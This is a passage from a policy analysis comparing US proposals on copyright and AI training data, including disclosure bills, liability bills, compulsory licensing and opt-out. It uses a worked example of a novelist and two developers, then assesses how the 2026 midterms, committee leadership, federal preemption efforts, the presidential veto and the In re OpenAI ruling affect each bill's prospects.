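Compulsory licensing has protected competition better than its unpopularity suggests. Congress created the 1909 music license because it feared a monopoly in player-piano rolls, and the license let any manufacturer use the same songs at the same rate. If Congress grants the antitrust exemption, it could get much of that benefit without setting prices by requiring any organization that uses the exemption to offer the same terms to every similar developer, as ASCAP already must for businesses that play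 music. Without that condition, the exemption would let a group of major publishers license their works to one AI company and refuse its competitors.

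## How the proposals compare and what could pass in 2027

Suppose a novelist wrote one novel, registered it promptly and kept the copyright. Without asking permission, a large developer copied her novel and 99,999 other registered books to train a general-purpose model that anyone can download. A start-up, also without asking permission, then fine-tuned that model on 200 registered novels, including hers, and sells the result as a writing assistant.

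The table shows how each proposal would affect the three of them. It assumes that the law took effect before the training began and that every book has a different author. The damages are the ordinary minimums, and a court could award far more. The license fees are based on the $5,000 per book that HarperCollins negotiated.

| Proposal | Novelist | Start-up | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House plan (current law, plus optional joint bargaining) | Can sue each company, but may lose on fair use | Owes nothing if training is fair use, at least $150,000 if not | Owes nothing if training is fair use, at least $75 million if not |
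| TRAIN Act | Learns whether each company used her book | Answers requests about its 200 novels | Answers requests about 100,000 books and gives owners evidence against it |
| CLEAR Act | Can look for her book in a public database | Lists 200 novels before release, or risks a penalty of $5,000 or more | Lists 100,000 books, or risks up to $2.5 million a year |
| S. 2367 | At least $1,000 from each company | At least $200,000 | At least $100 million |
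| COPIED Media Act | Her losses, if her e-book carried a label | Owes those losses if it knew about the labels | Same, but can keep using old unlabeled files |
| Blackburn draft | At least $750 from each company, with no fair use defense | At least $150,000, and perhaps more for works in the original model | At least $75 million |
| Compulsory license | A set fee, which she cannot refuse | $1 million | $500 million |
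| Opt-out | Nothing, unless she objects | Free use of novels whose owners have not objected | Same |

The novelist would rarely find it worth suing alone for these minimums, because a federal lawsuit costs far more than $1,000. She would need a class action, as in *Bartz*, or a lawyer who would take the case in the hope of recovering fees from the developer. The Copyright Office has a small-claims tribunal for disputes worth up to $30,000, but a company can decline to take part.

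Under the liability bills, using works without permission could cost a company less than licensing them. Blackburn's draft would make the start-up owe at least $150,000 for using the 200 novels without permission, while licenses would cost $1 million, so a company that expected to pay only the minimum would save money by not getting licenses. The risk of a much larger award for willful infringement should deter a large developer, but it may not deter a start-up that has little money to lose and could go bankrupt.

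### What the proposals share and where they differ

None of the four bills introduced in the Senate would declare training lawful, and each has sponsors from both parties. All four also depend on developers knowing what is in their training data. Without that knowledge, a developer cannot answer a subpoena properly, file a complete notice or ask the right people for consent. Congress could therefore help all four proposals work by requiring developers to record where they got each file. Those records would be useful even if the courts decide that training on lawfully acquired works is always fair use.

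Congress could require both disclosure, as the TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act would, and permission, as S. 2367, the COPIED Media Act and Blackburn's draft would. A novelist can't enforce a right to refuse if she never finds out that her work was copied, which is presumably why Blackburn's draft also includes a subpoena provision.

The disclosure bills cover existing models, but the liability bills mostly do not. The disclosure bills and the pending lawsuits therefore matter most for a novel that a developer copied in 2023, while the liability bills could matter more for one that comes out in 2028.

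Delay can also hurt owners of older works. Many courts start the three-year limit for suing only when an owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it, but developers can argue that publicity about AI training should have alerted every author years ago. If Congress passes the TRAIN Act in 2029, some owners may learn about the copying too late to sue.

The remaining disagreement is over who should decide whether training needs permission. The disclosure bills and the White House plan leave that to judges, while Blackburn would have Congress decide. S. 2367 and the COPIED Media Act would create separate legal claims, which would make the judges' answer much less important.

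### The new majorities

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on November 3, according to Miller's *Balance of power latest* (2026). Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026) reported on election night that Democrats had gained a net four Senate seats, for a majority of at least 51–49.

The midterms produced a weak mandate on copyright. *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (PBS News, 2026) attributed the Senate victory to voters' frustration with President Trump. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith and two co-authors observe that AI in general was rarely the main issue of the campaign. They think the new Congress could still produce a federal AI standard and tougher oversight, but they don't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

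Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 51 Democrats would need nine Republicans. That requirement will probably survive into 2027, since Schumer defeated a challenge from Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to change how the filibuster works (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). Three Republicans have sponsored a disclosure bill: Hawley and Blackburn the TRAIN Act, and Curtis the CLEAR Act. Even if every Democrat voted for either bill, supporters would have to find about six more Republicans.

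None of the eight senators who sponsored the four bills was up for reelection in 2026, but Blackburn entered the race for governor of Tennessee. If she leaves the Senate in January to become governor, her draft will need a new sponsor and the TRAIN Act will have only one Republican sponsor in the Senate. In the House, where every seat was on the ballot, any returning member can reintroduce the bill.

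### Who will run the committees

A committee chair largely decides which bills get a hearing or a markup, so the new chairs may matter more than the number of sponsors. Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*, published the day after the election, reports that Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island plans to succeed the retiring Dick Durbin as the top Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee. The law firm expects Jamie Raskin of Maryland to chair House Judiciary. The Senate committee will lose Durbin, who argued at the 2025 hearing that anyone who uses someone else's work to make money should pay for it.

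It is less clear who will lead the intellectual property subcommittees. Thom Tillis, who chairs the Senate subcommittee, did not seek reelection. Adam Schiff, its top Democrat and a sponsor of both the TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act, is a natural candidate to succeed him. In the House, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, chairs the subcommittee, and Hank Johnson of Georgia is its top Democrat. Neither Schiff nor Johnson is certain to become chair, because the parties can reshuffle assignments in January.

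MLex's *US midterm elections reshape congressional IP leadership, cloud patent reform prospects* reports that some of the most influential lawmakers on intellectual property are leaving. Policy advocates told MLex that the turnover could still be an opportunity for progress on copyright and other subjects. Advocates have an incentive to sound hopeful, but a new chair can revive a bill that the previous chair ignored.

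The COPIED Media Act has a different route, through the Senate Commerce Committee. Its lead sponsor, Maria Cantwell of Washington, is the committee's top Democrat and in line to become chair. As chair, she could schedule a markup of her own bill, which the TRAIN Act's sponsors can't do for theirs. But she may give priority to AI issues other than copyright. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October she unveiled a framework for addressing "catastrophic" risks from AI.

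Oversight may also take up much of the committees' time. Jenner & Block expects it to be the Senate Democrats' immediate priority, and lists costs, health care and the Iran war as their other themes. Some of that oversight could concern copyright. Under current rules, most House committee chairs can issue subpoenas on their own, while the Senate Judiciary chair generally needs the top Republican's agreement or a committee vote. Raskin would therefore find it easier than Whitehouse to demand the Justice Department's drafts of its statement supporting OpenAI.

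### The June hearing and lobbying by both industries

The June 30, 2026, hearing suggests that AI training is not a top copyright priority for the House. The hearing notice from House Judiciary Committee Republicans does not mention training, and none of the five witnesses worked for an AI developer. They were the president of SAG-AFTRA, a lawyer from the film company Amblin, the head of a software trade group, an executive from the anti-piracy company IP House, and Bhamati Viswanathan, the law professor who had testified at the Senate's 2025 hearing.

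Training came up anyway when Sean Astin, SAG-AFTRA's president, criticized AI companies for using copyrighted material and performers' likenesses without permission. "Opt-out isn't consent," he told the members, according to Legis1. Chris Mohr of the Software & Information Industry Association warned that new laws could accidentally restrict legitimate technology. Issa wanted lawmakers to adapt copyright law to generative AI. He, Johnson, Raskin and the committee's chair, Jim Jordan, all took the largely noncommittal position that creative industries should be protected without unnecessary barriers to AI.

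Several witnesses endorsed site blocking, which would let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy websites. This could affect training indirectly, because many shadow libraries operate abroad. But an order to a home internet provider would do little to stop a developer that rents servers in another country. Site blocking may be easier to pass than a training bill, but copyright owners could not rely on it as a substitute.

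The two industries are also lobbying on partly different subjects. Actors and record labels want the NO FAKES Act as well as training bills, while Mohr's association has reservations about parts of that act. In California, the state Chamber of Commerce and the technology group TechNet opposed A.B. 412, which would have let copyright owners ask developers about their works. According to a 2025 California Assembly analysis, the two groups were concerned that the bill would interfere with pending lawsuits, reveal trade secrets and prove unworkable, and that federal law might preempt it. They could make most of these arguments against the TRAIN Act, but not the one about preemption, because the TRAIN Act would itself be federal law.

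### A federal AI law as a vehicle

Attaching a training bill to federal preemption of state AI laws could give it its best chance of passing, because many technology companies and the White House want preemption. Companies would rather follow one national law than fifty state laws. Supporters of preemption need Democratic votes and could offer protections for creators in return.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of this kind on June 4, 2026. Two more members of each party joined them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use the models. The largest developers would have to publish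 plans for preventing catastrophic risks.

The draft is mainly about safety, but it would also affect copyright owners. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, confirms that the draft would override A.B. 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Its objection to the California law is that it applies to companies of every size. It says federal transparency rules would focus on the largest developers, but the rules it describes concern safety risks rather than the sources of training data. Copyright owners would therefore lose a modest source of information without getting a comparable one in return.

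Trahan's office also lists copyright among the general laws that the draft would preserve. Copyright is almost entirely federal law, though, so a clause that overrides state laws would hardly have threatened it. The clause could instead override state disclosure rules that copyright owners might want to keep.

The TRAIN Act is short and leaves fair use alone, and adding it to a bill like this would fill that gap. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, MacKenzie listed state laws protecting artists and creators among those the draft threatened. He wrote the article for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the draft and ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support preemption. A federal disclosure right would address part of that complaint, although the group objects to preemption for many other reasons.

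The sponsors of the two bills would first have to settle a disagreement about small companies. Trahan's office wants to spare start-ups from reporting, while the TRAIN Act applies to them. They could compromise by limiting the subpoena to developers with revenue above a set threshold. The House draft already uses a $500 million threshold for its main safety duties. A revenue threshold would exempt the start-up in the table, but the novelist could then not subpoena it about her book, even though the evidence of harm is strongest for fine-tuning on a particular author's work.

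Committee jurisdiction is another obstacle. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Judiciary Committee handles copyright, and its chair would expect a say in any copyright provision. Two committees can work on one bill, but either can delay it.

The draft went no further in that form. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk but mentions no copyright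 provisions.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a markup of the FRONTIER Act in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). McDaniel (2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but cautioned that they might not do so quickly. Like the copyright bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January, so its sponsors could reconsider what to include when they reintroduce it.

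A large bill can also work against copyright owners. Technology companies could ask for a clause declaring training lawful, or for a ban on state disclosure laws without a federal law to replace them. Owners would then have to choose between opposing the whole bill and accepting a bad clause to get other provisions they want.

### The president's veto

President Trump can veto any of these bills, and Congress can override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, that would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. The 51 Senate Democrats would need 16 Republicans to join them.

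Trump is most likely to veto Blackburn's draft, even though it is named after him, because it would decide the fair use question that his administration wants Congress to leave alone. S. 2367 and the COPIED Media Act face a similar risk because they would make developers pay for training that the administration considers lawful. The TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act do not conflict with the White House's request. He might still not sign them, but he would have less reason to refuse, especially if they came with the preemption he has asked for.

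The TRAIN Act therefore seems to have the best prospects of the bills on training. It has Republican sponsors in both chambers, leaves fair use to the courts and could fit into a larger AI bill. But the NO FAKES Act seems more likely to pass in 2027, because it has cleared a Senate committee and the TRAIN Act has not.

### How a ruling in *In re OpenAI* could change the incentives

Judge Stein's ruling on fair use could change who wants Congress to act. If OpenAI wins, developers will have more reason to argue that courts should settle the question, and copyright owners will ask Congress for a right to refuse the use of their work in training. If OpenAI loses, it will appeal, but developers may also ask Congress for an exception or an affordable license, and owners would then urge Congress to wait.

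Copyright owners have won rights from Congress before after losing in court. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that player-piano rolls did not infringe the copyright in the songs they played. Congress gave songwriters control over such recordings the next year, but with a compulsory license. In 1968 and 1974 the Court held that cable companies could retransmit television broadcasts without permission. Congress reversed that in 1976, again with a compulsory license.

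In both cases the owners won payment but not the power to refuse use of their work, and the second correction came eight years after the first ruling. Compulsory licensing for AI training could gain supporters if the courts rule firmly for developers, because owners who expect to get nothing may settle for a set fee.

Stein could also rule as Alsup did in *Bartz*, approving the training but not the use of pirated copies. Copyright owners would then most want to know where each developer got its files, which a TRAIN Act subpoena would not reveal. If Stein rules that way before the sponsors reintroduce the bill, they would have good reason to also require developers to disclose the source of each copy.
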